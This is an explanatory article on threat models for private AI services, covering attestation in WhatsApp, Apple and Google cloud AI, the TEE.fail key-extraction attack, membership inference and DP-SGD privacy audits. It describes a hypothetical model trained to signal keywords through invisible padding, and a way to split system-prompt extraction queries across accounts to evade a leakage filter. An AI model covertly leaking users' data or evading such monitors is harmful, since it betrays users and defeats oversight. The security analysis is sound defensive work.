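Attestation gives the phone evidence that it has reached such a machine. When the virtual machine starts, a security processor on the chip computes a hash of the startup software. The hash is a short code that changes if any bit of the software changes. For each connection, the virtual machine generates a key pair and keeps the private key. The security processor then signs a report that ties together the software's hash, the public key and a random number from the phone. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The processor signs with a key unique to that chip, and AMD's certificates confirm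 that the chip is genuine.

The phone checks the signature, the random number and the firmware version. It also checks that the software's hash is in the log Cloudflare keeps for Meta. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages. Otherwise it encrypts the messages so that only the approved virtual machine can read them.

According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company checks its servers' attestation internally and then lets approved servers use a secret key. The phone checks only that the server can use this key, so it relies on Google to have examined the attestation evidence. With WhatsApp, the phone examines that evidence itself.

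Graphics processors do most of the computation for a large model, and their protection has gaps. In Meta's system, the virtual machine checks a separate attestation from the NVIDIA processor and opens an encrypted channel to it. But the processor's memory is not encrypted, and neither are the links that connect processors of this generation when a model needs several. Those links would carry activations, from which an attacker can often recover the text. Meta argues that the memory is hard to reach because it is in the same package as the chip, and that the links are very fast and nobody currently sells equipment to tap them.

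### Which observers each service excludes

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, originally ran only on Apple chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes its extension to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel and NVIDIA processors and uses Google's Titan security chip. The table compares the extended version with the other two services.

| Service | Observers it is meant to stop | Observers outside the promise | What outsiders can check |
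|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on Google Cloud | People with privileged access to the host, supply-chain attackers | None named in the announcement | All program files, with research tools and access to live test machines |
| WhatsApp | Meta insiders, suppliers, other users | Meta and a hardware supplier acting together | Program files and a list of authorised machines, but not model weights or system prompts |
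| Google | Insiders, alone or in groups | Google acting as a whole company, according to its reviewers | Hashes of program files; inspection of attestation was still planned in November 2025 |

Google promises in its document that a user's data is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system for Google and found strong protection against rogue employees, but not if "Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose the data (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*). For example, the company could have its central authorisation system approve a modified server that copies everything it receives.

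The reviewers consider this power unavoidable, because whoever designs a chip can build in a way to extract data. This is a good argument about Google, which designs the chips that run its models, but a weaker one when one company designs the chips and another runs the service. Meta would need AMD's help to forge an attestation in the normal way, though this makes AMD another company users have to trust. Apple says that for components that could expose user data, its attestation depends on at least two independent suppliers. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026, so results from tests run during that period may not apply to the finished service.

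A published program file also lets a researcher look for code that copies messages, while a hash alone only lets her confirm that two machines run the same program. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools and rewards the company offers for this work.

Even a correct attestation covers only what happens inside the approved program. If a WhatsApp user's question needs current information, the model writes a web search and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Each prompt can trigger up to five searches of 100 characters, so up to 500 characters based on a private conversation can leave the protected machine. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the searches, and it lets the user see them and turn them off. But a search for a rare illness in a small town could still identify someone.

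*PCC* (2024), a commentary by the security firm Trail of Bits on Apple's original announcement, notes that Apple can promise to keep no data after answering a request only if it does not use the service for training, because a trained model retains something of its training data.

### What the reviewers found

A team at Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing the WhatsApp system in February 2025, before its launch. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 findings, eight of them high-severity. Meta had resolved 16 and partly resolved four by the final fix review. None of the eight unresolved findings was of high or medium severity.

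Two of the high-severity problems show how attestation can succeed on a compromised machine. The virtual machine read a settings file from the host, and the attested hash did not cover this file. An insider could have used it to load a malicious program without changing the hash, so phones would still have sent their messages to that machine. The host could also supply false hardware descriptions that altered the virtual machine's memory during startup, again without changing the hash. Meta fixed both problems.

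Meta only partly resolved a high-severity problem with the public log. Outsiders could not rebuild the program files from public source code, which made a hidden change hard to find. Hess and colleagues imagine an engineer who alters the startup program so that it compares only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. The log would record the altered program, which would behave normally in tests. But an attacker could find a malicious file whose hash matches those four bytes after about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. Meta has since automated its builds and says it is working towards letting outsiders reproduce them.

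heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities across this review and a separate one by NCC Group. That total is a poor measure of risk, since 12 of the 28 in the Trail of Bits review were merely informational. The scope of a review is more useful to know. Hess and colleagues assumed that Meta insiders might have physical access to the servers, but did not attempt physical tampering or study physical side channels. Anderson and colleagues did not examine Google's AMD-based confidential computing platform at all, although several parts of the service depend on it. Neither review is therefore evidence that the hardware would withstand an attacker who opened the server.

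### Reading a secret without decrypting it

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack of this kind. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026), a later summary of the work, describes a device that sits between a server's processor and a memory module and records the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

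The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The device could watch only one memory channel, while the Intel machines had at least 16. The researchers therefore modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.

The attack worked without breaking the encryption, because the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise a value when it appears again, even without being able to read it.

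This is enough to steal a signing key. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the signer picks a new secret number k for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s × k = z + r × d (mod q)

where z is computed from the signed message, d is the private key and q is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can therefore calculate the private key:

d = (s × k − z) / r (mod q)

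To produce the signature, the program fills a table with precomputed values and then uses one entry for each small piece of k. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry and recognises it when the program uses it. With a 16-entry table, each match reveals four bits of k, so 64 matches would reveal a 256-bit k.

Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for software running without protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so a language-model application they ran outside any trusted environment still passed the checks. A user who trusted those checks would have sent prompts to a machine whose operator could read them.

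Researchers recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. The program used constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on the secret. This protects against an attacker who measures running time, but it did not stop one who could recognise repeated ciphertexts. AMD had also added a feature that hides the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from a device attached to the memory bus.

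The Hacker News (2025) noted that two other attacks on trusted environments had appeared only weeks earlier. The same kind of weakness can expose a provider's model as well as a customer's text. A timeline of such flaws on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels.

### Does "out of scope" work for a rented machine?

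Intel and AMD responded that attacks requiring physical access are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither company intends to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, a software update can't change the encryption in existing processors. The deterministic method gave up some security to protect more memory. An earlier Intel design without this weakness could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version can protect a terabyte.

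The manufacturers had already stated in their technical documents that these processors rely on the operator for physical security, so they did not break a promise. Excluding physical attacks matters little to a bank that runs its own servers and is worried about hackers taking over the hypervisor. But someone who rents a server, or uses an app that runs on one, may want protection from the operator, who has physical access. For this customer, the exclusion leaves the main observer out of the threat model.

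Trusted hardware still helps such a customer. Without it, any administrator with sufficient remote access could read prompts, perhaps thousands at a time. Trusted hardware forces an attacker to open a server and install equipment, unless the software has flaws. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, so an attack by a few employees becomes much less likely. But the operator controls the guards and cameras, so they don't protect the customer if the company itself decides to read the prompts or a government compels it to.

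An attacker may not need to enter the data centre. If a service accepts attestation reports from any genuine processor, someone could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to sign reports for a fake machine. Some blockchain networks make this easy by letting anyone with a valid attestation join. When Hess and colleagues reviewed WhatsApp's attestation, it was not tied to Meta's own machines, so they recommended strict control over which processors can join. Meta's current white paper includes authorised machines among the items it logs, and Apple keeps a public-style ledger of the Google hardware it uses. These lists can keep out an attacker's own server, but they don't show whether anyone has tapped a listed server. To address this, Hess and colleagues recommended tamper-evident protection and records of who has handled each processor.

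The services also try to prevent an attacker from directing a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine. WhatsApp sends the initial connection through an outside company that hides the user's internet address, and uses credentials that don't identify her. Suppose the service has 10,000 machines, an attacker has tapped one, and each request goes to a random machine. A single request then has a 0.01% chance of exposure. But a user who makes ten requests a day has about a 31% chance of sending at least one to the tapped machine within a year:

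1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,650 ≈ 0.31

Random routing therefore protects one particular message well but protects a frequent user much less. It also works better against targeting than against bulk collection, since an attacker who taps a machine can read whatever arrives there.

Tapping memory has become cheaper, which is also a reason to doubt Meta's argument about the links between graphics processors. Equipment that attackers can't buy this year may be on sale later, so a provider that relies on its absence needs to check the market regularly.

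### What isolation leaves visible

Anderson and colleagues found that Google added no padding to its encrypted messages, so an observer could infer the length of requests and replies. They judged the lengths to be of little use by themselves, but warned that they might help someone guess the content. Hess and colleagues found the same problem in WhatsApp's replies, and Meta left it unresolved because it considered the impact low.

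That judgement is reasonable for an ordinary model, but a dishonest operator can use the length of replies to reveal more information. Hess and colleagues describe engineers who train a model to add many invisible characters to its reply whenever the messages contain certain keywords. The user sees a normal summary, while the engineers find the unusually long replies in the encrypted traffic. Outside researchers would struggle to detect this because Meta keeps the model weights private.

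By the earlier counting argument, the length of a reply can reveal at most about 12 bits if it can be anywhere from 1 to 4,000 bytes. Padding every reply to the next multiple of 1,000 bytes leaves four possible lengths, which lowers the limit to 2 bits. These limits hold however the engineers train the model, but they don't cover what the engineers could signal through timing.

Even if the text stays secret, the timing of a request can reveal when a call or email arrived, because a phone may request a summary immediately. Anderson and colleagues also found that timing might let an attacker link requests to users despite the relay that hides their addresses. They rated the problem hard to exploit, and Google replied, in a statement included in their report, that traffic from many users adds enough noise to make such matching difficult. This is plausible for a busy service, but the report gives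 no measurement of the noise.

Memory-access patterns can also leak information. In a Prime and Probe attack, a program fills a processor's cache with its own data, waits, and then times how quickly it can read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache another program has used. A tokeniser looks up pieces of the user's text in a table, so the parts of memory it reads can depend on that text. Hess and colleagues found that tokenisation might leak user data in this way. AMD excludes such attacks from the scope of its protection, which leaves software developers to defend against them. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to prevent side-channel attacks.

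Meta prevents prompt caching from leaking information between customers by discarding the key-value cache after each request. It still exports some measurements from the protected machines, including processor use, memory use and the graphics processor's power draw. Meta limits how often it reports the system measurements because a detailed record of a machine's activity could show how long each request took.

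### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because the server never holds the decryption key. An attacker who stole an attestation key or tapped a memory module would then learn nothing about the prompt. Secure multi-party computation also avoids relying on one chip, but the companies that share the work could recover the data if enough of them colluded.

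Both are still too slow for large models. Anderson and colleagues say homomorphic encryption is "many orders of magnitude" from being efficient enough, and they expect practical AI services to need unencrypted data inside the processor for the foreseeable future. In 2025, Thomas and colleagues reported slowdowns of at least 1,000 times. At 1,000 times, a summary that normally takes five seconds would take 83 minutes. Even then, the server's operator could still see when each request arrived and how much encrypted data it contained.

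## Observers of trained weights and of the training run

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can search its weights for traces of its training data. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on its patients' skin photographs and publishes the weights for other clinics to use. A stranger might then be able to find out whether a particular patient's photograph was in the training set. A contractor who ran the training and kept copies of the model from every stage might learn more.

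### Do weights reveal more than outputs?

An observer who has the weights can compute every score the classifier would return, so they can infer membership in the training set at least as well as someone who sees only the scores. Researchers disagree about whether having the weights lets an observer do better.

Sablayrolles and colleagues argued in 2019 that they can't. Let ℓ(θ, z) be the loss of a model with weights θ on the patient's record z, which measures how wrong the model's prediction is. They assumed that training produces weights θ with a probability proportional to exp(−total loss / T), where T describes how random the training is. If D is the rest of the training data, then

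P(θ | D with z) / P(θ | D without z) = constant × exp(−ℓ(θ, z) / T)

The loss on D cancels out. The constant depends on the data but not on θ, so the weights matter only through the loss on z. Someone who sees the model's scores and knows the correct label can calculate that loss without the weights.

Suri, Zhang and Evans rejected the assumption about training in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024). Developers usually train models by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each based on a random batch of records. Some weights therefore vary more than others, and their distribution differs from the one in the 2019 proof. Suppose training moves one weight by about 10 units at random and another by only 0.1. If a record shifts the steadier weight by 1, the effect is easy to detect, but the same shift in the other weight would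 be hard to distinguish from random variation. Both shifts could change the loss on the record by the same amount, so the loss alone can't distinguish them. The paper therefore proposes an attack that also uses the curvature of the loss around the trained weights.

Their argument shows that weights can reveal more, but not how much more. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from a new attack that needs the weights. The attack starts with random noise and adjusts it until the model's internal activations resemble those for the candidate photograph. It then gives the resulting image to GLiR, an existing detector that infers membership from gradients, which describe how the loss would change if the weights changed.

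The table shows what share of members the attacks found on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Random guessing at that error rate would find 1% of members.

| Model | Best of four earlier attacks | LeakBoost |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| ViT-4 | 1.0% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

This doesn't settle the dispute, because all four earlier attacks also use the weights. They also did little better than guessing, so they are weak baselines. Taub and colleagues chose their attack's settings using 2,000 known members of each model's training set. An auditor would have such a list, but a stranger who downloaded the weights usually wouldn't.

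The synthetic images helped GLiR but made little difference to the three other detectors, so an evaluator who tried only those three could easily have concluded that probing the activations was useless.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A training method M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible observations,

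P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, often 1 in 100,000. Apart from that allowance, an observation can multiply the odds that a record was in the data by at most e^ε. An observer who starts with even odds can end up at most 73% sure at ε = 1, 88% sure at ε = 2 and 99.97% sure at ε = 8. These limits hold even if the observer knows every other record.

Values of ε as high as 8 are common because stronger privacy makes models less accurate. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite 2022 results on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy at an ε of about 1 was 60%, and getting above 80% took an ε of about 8. Models without this protection exceed 99%. Many developers therefore accept a high ε and hope that the real leakage is much lower than that ε allows.

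The standard private training method is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch and computes a separate gradient for each record in it.
2. It clips each gradient, which means shortening any that is longer than a limit C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.
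4. It uses the noisy sum to update the weights.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C. Noise proportional to C can then hide whether the record was included.

### Why the proof grants every intermediate model

Each noisy step is differentially private on its own, but training takes many steps, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Composition theorems combine the privacy bounds for the separate steps into one bound for the whole run. This bound applies to a full-history observer, such as the clinic's contractor, who sees the model after every step. The stranger is a final-model observer, a position the privacy literature calls the "hidden state" threat model. The same bound holds for the stranger, who sees less, but it may be higher than necessary.

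Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, explain that the proof assumes the attacker has this access because no known proof for neural networks in general works without it. The assumption is not a prediction about real attackers. The proof also assumes that the attacker can choose a gradient directly instead of a photograph, because the clipping and noise apply to gradients.

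Both assumptions are realistic in federated learning, where several organisations train a model together. Each organisation receives the current model, computes gradients on its own data and sends the gradients back. If the clinic trains alone and publishes only the final weights, the attacker has far less information than the assumptions imply.

Better proofs have already reduced the bound. According to Nasr and colleagues, adding up the privacy loss from each training step gives an ε far above 10,000 for an accurate network, while a method from 2016 proves values below 10 for the same algorithm. They asked whether the bound could be lowered further without changing the assumptions about the attacker.

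### How an audit measures ε

Auditors test the bound by attacking it. An auditor designs a special record, called a canary, such as a photograph with the wrong label. They train many models, half of them with the canary, and an attack guesses which half each model belongs to. Let TPR be the share of models trained with the canary that the attack identifies, and FPR the share of the other models that it wrongly flags. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, so

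ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

Suppose δ is close to 0 and the attack wrongly flags 5% of the models trained without the canary. If it correctly flags 30% of the models trained with the canary, ε must be at least ln 6, or about 1.79. If it correctly flags only 8%, the lower bound on ε falls to about 0.47.

An auditor can also use the attack's "no" answers, because the definition applies in both directions:

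ε ≥ ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / (1 − TPR)]

An attack that identifies 99% of the models with the canary but wrongly flags 20% of those without it gives 1.60 by the earlier formula and 4.38 by this one. The auditor can report the larger figure.

These calculations treat the measured rates as exact. To allow for sampling error, the auditor uses the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. With rates of 30% and 5%, this reduces the lower bound on ε from 1.79 to about 1.4 if there are 1,000 models of each kind, and to about 0.6 if there are 100. Even an attack that made no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind could show only that ε is at least 5.60.

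Allowing for sampling error can explain much of the difference between an audited ε and a proven one. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, on models with a proven bound of 4, the attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. Those rates alone give an ε of 2.14, but the researchers reported 0.31 after allowing for sampling error.

An audit can show that a privacy claim is false. If a developer claims an ε of 1 and an audit shows at least 1.4, then the proof is wrong, the code is wrong, or the audit was unlucky at its stated confidence level. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, note that researchers have found privacy bugs in many implementations. They also write that an audit that finds no violation can assure programmers, at some level of confidence, that the guarantee holds. This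 is true only if the audit is tight, meaning its result is close to the real leakage.

Training hundreds of copies of a large model is usually too expensive, so some newer audits use a single training run. They include or leave out each of many canaries at random and count how often the attack correctly guesses which were included. If it guesses correctly for 70% of a very large number of canaries, ε is at least ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, ignoring δ. Annamalai and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on auditing and found that such methods still give loose bounds for DP-SGD. The only audits that needed few runs, left the algorithm unchanged and gave tight bounds were for simple mechanisms, such as adding noise to a single sum.

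### Seeing less or controlling less

Nasr and colleagues used audits to find out which of the proof's assumptions matter. They compared six attackers on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Purchase (shopping records). On MNIST with a proven bound of 2, the weakest attacker did no better than chance, while the strongest came close to the bound. The table lists the attackers in order of strength, with results from several of the tests.

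| Attacker | Sees | Controls | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| API user | Confidence scores | Nothing in training; the canary is an ordinary record | 0.31 of a proven 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| Poisoner | Final model | One crafted record | Higher than for the API user on every dataset |
| Poisoner with history | Every model | The same crafted record | 0.25 of a proven 2 (Purchase) |
| Adaptive poisoner | Every model | A new crafted record at each step | 0.37 of a proven 2 (Purchase) |
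| Gradient attacker | Every model | A crafted gradient | 0.3 of a proven 1 |
| Dataset attacker | Every model | A crafted gradient, all other data and the learning rate | 3.6 of a proven 4 |

The dataset attacker labels every record except the canary as the untrained model would, so those records produce no gradients that could hide the canary. The attacker also sets the learning rate to zero so that noise can't change the weights. The proof has to cover these choices even though nobody would train a useful model this way.

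The researchers write that the measured ε falls substantially when the attacker sees only the final model, but most of the drop in these experiments comes from the attacker controlling less. The strongest attackers saw more, but they also controlled gradients or data, which none of the final-model attackers could do. Only one comparison in the table changes the attacker's view while keeping their control the same, and there the poisoner did only slightly better when given every intermediate model. This fits the researchers' other conclusion, that the final model is almost as useful to an attacker as all the earlier ones.

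That doesn't make the training history worthless. The poisoner with history used only the average or maximum loss on the canary across all the models and ignored how the weights changed between steps. The adaptive poisoner needed the current model to design each new record, and this raised the measured ε on Purchase by about half. In that case, seeing more helped because it let the attacker control more. (The researchers also ran the dataset attack a million times and the others only 1,000 times, so some of its advantage comes from a smaller allowance for sampling error.)

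None of the six attackers could control gradients while seeing only the final model. Testing that combination would show whether hiding the training history protects against an attacker with strong control.

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" make such gaps hard to notice. Taub and colleagues call an attacker who has the trained weights "white-box". Annamalai and colleagues report that auditors use "black-box" for an attacker who can add one record and see only the algorithm's final output. DP-SGD's final output is the trained model, so someone who downloads the clinic's weights could fit both labels.

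Annamalai and colleagues avoid the problem by stating separately which models the attacker sees and what kind of canary the attacker can insert. Modi and colleagues similarly separate the auditor's access (the final model alone or the full history) from what the auditor may alter (inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, or gradients).

### When hiding the history helps

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) tested a combination that had not been tested before: the attacker chooses a sequence of gradients before training begins but never sees an intermediate model. Each gradient has the maximum length C and only one nonzero entry, so it affects a single weight. After training, the attacker measures how far that weight has moved from its starting value, which the attacker is assumed to know.

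Suppose the crafted gradient enters every one of T steps and the other records hardly affect the chosen weight. The learning rate and batch size scale everything equally, so they can be left out. The crafted gradients then move the weight by TC in total, while the noise has a standard deviation of σC√T. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between training with and without the canary is

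TC / (σC√T) = √T / σ

With σ = 10 and 100 steps, the shift in the final weight is one standard deviation of its noise. An observer of the full history would see 100 separate noisy values, each shifted by the same amount. The best way to use them is to add them up, but the final weight already contains their sum, so the history gives this observer no advantage.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a crafted gradient in all 250 steps, the audit matched the proven bound, so hiding the intermediate models gives no added privacy in this case. In large networks the attacker could pick any weight, because the ordinary gradients were spread across so many weights. Picking an arbitrary weight failed in a network with only 68 weights, but the attacker still came close to the bound by simulating the training first and choosing the weight that changed least.

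A record normally enters only some of the steps. Cebere and colleagues also inserted the crafted gradient every 5 or 25 steps, lengthening training to keep the number of insertions the same. The final weight then contains noise from the steps in between. By the same simplified calculation, inserting the gradient every 25 steps makes the difference one-fifth as large. A full-history observer who knows the batches can ignore the steps without the crafted gradient, but a final-model observer can't. The audits fell below the proven bound, and the gap grew with the interval between insertions.

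This calculation assumes that the canary doesn't affect the other records' gradients. For convex losses, where every path downhill leads to the lowest value, theorists can prove that such effects don't help the attacker much. If the learning rate is small enough, two models that differ slightly will not move further apart when the same records update both, while each step adds fresh noise. In the simplest case, a record used only once leaves a shift of C in noise of σC√T, so the shift shrinks relative to the noise in proportion to 1/√T. Feldman and colleagues called this privacy amplification by iteration in 2018. In 2022, Altschuler and Talwar proved that for convex losses, the total privacy loss to a final-model observer eventually stops growing as training continues.

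The training loss of a neural network is not convex, so a small early difference can grow. To study the worst case, Cebere and colleagues let the attacker choose the loss function as well. The crafted gradient enters only at the first step. After that, the ordinary gradients have the largest size allowed and point in one of two opposite directions, depending on which side of a threshold the weight is on, so the later steps can preserve the trace of the first.

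When batches were large relative to the noise, the measured ε stayed at its first-step level throughout the 25 steps, so hiding the history gave no protection. When batches were small relative to the noise, ε fell and then levelled off above zero. This suggests that hiding the history can help neural networks, though less than in the convex case, but it doesn't prove it, because another loss function might preserve the trace better. The result also means that, for non-convex models in general, continuing to train with noise can't be relied on to make a model forget a record completely.

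Real attackers may be unable to create records with these gradients. Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024 that an attacker who designs the network and its starting weights can make an ordinary record produce nearly the required gradient throughout training. Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that such a record could also steer all the other gradients, as their worst case requires.

Proofs for non-convex losses exist, but they need extra conditions. A 2023 result by Asoodeh and Diaz requires training either to keep the weights within a bounded region or to shrink them strongly at each step. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) also requires a bounded region and excludes losses whose gradients jump. Cebere and colleagues' worst case has such a jump at its threshold, so the two results are compatible. Ordinary training does not confine the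 weights this way, so the clinic couldn't use either proof without changing its method.

### A filter that defeats audits but leaves the bound unchanged

Modi and colleagues suggest that developers try to reduce the audited ε as well as the proven one. They add a filter to DP-SGD that scores each record by the largest entry in its gradient. After every pass through the data, the filter permanently drops the highest-scoring records, five per class for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Over 100 passes, this removes 8% to 10% of the data. Canaries are usually outliers with large gradients, and in one test the filter dropped a typical canary after about six passes.

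Choosing records to drop could itself reveal something about the data. The filter doesn't weaken the proven bound, because each score depends only on the record and on a model that the noise already protects. Suppose the canary has a score of 8 and the filter drops the two highest-scoring records:

| Dataset | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Without the canary | 9, 7, 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
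| With the canary | 9, 8, 7, 4, 2 | 7, 4, 2 |

The composition proof still works because the datasets still differ by one record, which is now the record with a score of 7 that the filter kept when it dropped the canary. The proven bound doesn't improve because the canary's presence still affects which other records the model learns from, even though an audit that looks for the canary may find nothing. The researchers checked whether the filter exposed other records in this way, and found none as exposed as a canary is in ordinary DP-SGD.

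The next table gives the audited ε before and after filtering for models with a proven bound of 10. The attacker controls one input and sees only the final model.

| Canary | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Image altered to mislead the model | 1.14 → 0.07 | 3.03 → 0 |
| Image with a wrong label | 0.47 → 0 | 2.45 → 0.69 |
| Image built from the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 → 0 | 3.46 → 0 |

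The filter usually reduced accuracy by no more than 1.5 percentage points, though one model trained on Purchase lost 4.6 points. In tests with simpler canaries, the audited ε rose slightly in three settings, which the researchers think sampling error may explain.

They also tried to evade their own filter by optimising a canary to keep its gradient below the threshold. This delayed the canary's removal to about the 17th pass on average, but also made it harder to detect. Without the filter, its audited ε was 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the image they started from. With the filter, its audited ε was 0.

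Another test compared the filter, used here without differential privacy, with HAMP, a defence that disguises a model's confidence. An attack that sees only labels found 28.5% of the canaries under HAMP, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members, and 0.95% under the filter. As with MemGuard, disguising the model's confidence didn't stop an attack on labels, whereas the filter stops the model from training further on the canary.

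### Why a low audited figure is not a guarantee

An audited ε of 0 means only that the attacks in that audit did not measurably beat chance. Modi and colleagues say that their figure is not a formal guarantee, and they expect it to rise as auditors develop better attacks. Some of their audits were also weak even without the filter. The one using a mislabelled image on CIFAR-10 gave an unfiltered ε of only 0.47 out of a possible 10, so a fall to 0 is little evidence that the filter provides protection.

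The filter is also good at finding the canaries because it removes outliers. Auditors choose outliers as canaries because models tend to memorise them. A record that reveals something private without producing an unusual gradient would stay in the training data. A record that the filter removes after six passes has already influenced the model. The clinic's contractor would still have the early models, so an audit of the published weights would reveal little about what the contractor could learn.

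The filter fails against attackers who control gradients. Modi and colleagues built an attack with two groups of canaries that cancel each other out:

500 × 1 = 600 × 5/6

The 500 canaries have gradients of size 1, and the 600 have gradients of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. Without the filter, the two groups cancel and leave little trace, and the audited ε for all the canaries together was 4.43. With the filter, training drops the 500 larger gradients and keeps the 600 smaller ones, which are no longer cancelled. The audited ε rose to 27.26, so the defence here caused most of the leakage that the audit found.

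That figure doesn't contradict the proven bound of 10, which applies to one record, not a group of 1,100. It also depends heavily on how the researchers converted error rates into ε. They trained 200 models with the canaries and 200 without. Even if an attack made no mistakes, the strict formulas would give an ε of only about 4. The researchers instead fitted a Gaussian curve to the error rates, a common shortcut that they warn can inflate the result. For a perfect attack, the shortcut gives about 27, so the attack probably made no mistakes and the audit produced the highest value it could.

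A simpler attack used 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to escape the filter. It also scored 27.26 with and without the filter. Since that is the maximum score, the audit can't show whether the filter made a difference to this attacker.

The researchers failed to reproduce the cancelling attack with ordinary inputs because they couldn't control the size of each record's gradient throughout training. The clinic can therefore rule out the attack in its known form by computing all the gradients itself, and it can exclude the full-history observer by keeping the intermediate models secret. Hospitals that train a model together by federated learning can't easily do either, because each hospital computes its own gradients and needs the current model to do so.

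## How evaluations choose and test the observer

A clinic that keeps its intermediate models secret assumes that nobody outside can see them. Each such assumption removes an observer from the threat model, so an evaluator has to state it and check whether it is true.

### What official texts ask for

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy of attacks, classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An evaluator could turn these headings into a checklist, but the guidance is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. Its chapter on predictive systems, such as the clinic's classifier, has a section on attacker knowledge, but its chapter on generative systems does not, even though a leaked or published system prompt can help a chatbot's attacker considerably.

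NIST's guidelines on differential privacy, SP 800-226 (2025), deal with a narrower kind of claim. An ε means little until the developer defines what counts as one record. If the clinic guarantees an ε of 1 for each photograph, the bound for a patient with ten photographs in the training set is 10, because the bounds add up. The guidelines also distinguish systems in which a trusted organisation holds the raw data from those in which people add noise before handing over their data. In the first kind, the organisation's staff may be able to see the raw data however small ε is.

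In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data from the model itself and the chance of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The clinic therefore couldn't publish the weights as anonymous after testing only a public interface. A finding that the model is anonymous could also go out of date if an attack that is now too expensive becomes affordable.

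The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to name the kinds of attacker that their security measures should stop, including outsiders and insiders. But the label "insider" would cover both a contractor who can read the logs and an engineer who can't.

Developers who sign the code also promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). This can include access to a model's internals and to versions without safety measures. But the code doesn't define what access is appropriate, and Hurel and colleagues found no common standard that does.

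None of these texts would clearly require the company behind the human-resources chatbot to state that its claim covers employees who read the replies but not the contractor who reads the logs. The Board's opinion comes closest, because it names two routes to the data, but it applies only to personal data.

### What recent evaluations include and leave out

Research papers are often more explicit. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* gives a full threat model for its filter, AdvGuard. The attacker is a remote customer who sees replies and refusals, chooses each query after reading the last result, and can mix attacks with innocent questions. The paper excludes side channels, access to the model's internals, accounts that work together, and attacks hidden in documents or tools. It also says that lower measured leakage doesn't prove confidentiality.

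Excluding cooperating accounts matters because AdvGuard looks for patterns only within a session. It must link 30 similar queries before it can examine the pattern of links for signs of an attack. An attacker who splits 300 queries evenly between 15 accounts has only 20 in each session, so AdvGuard would never examine the pattern.

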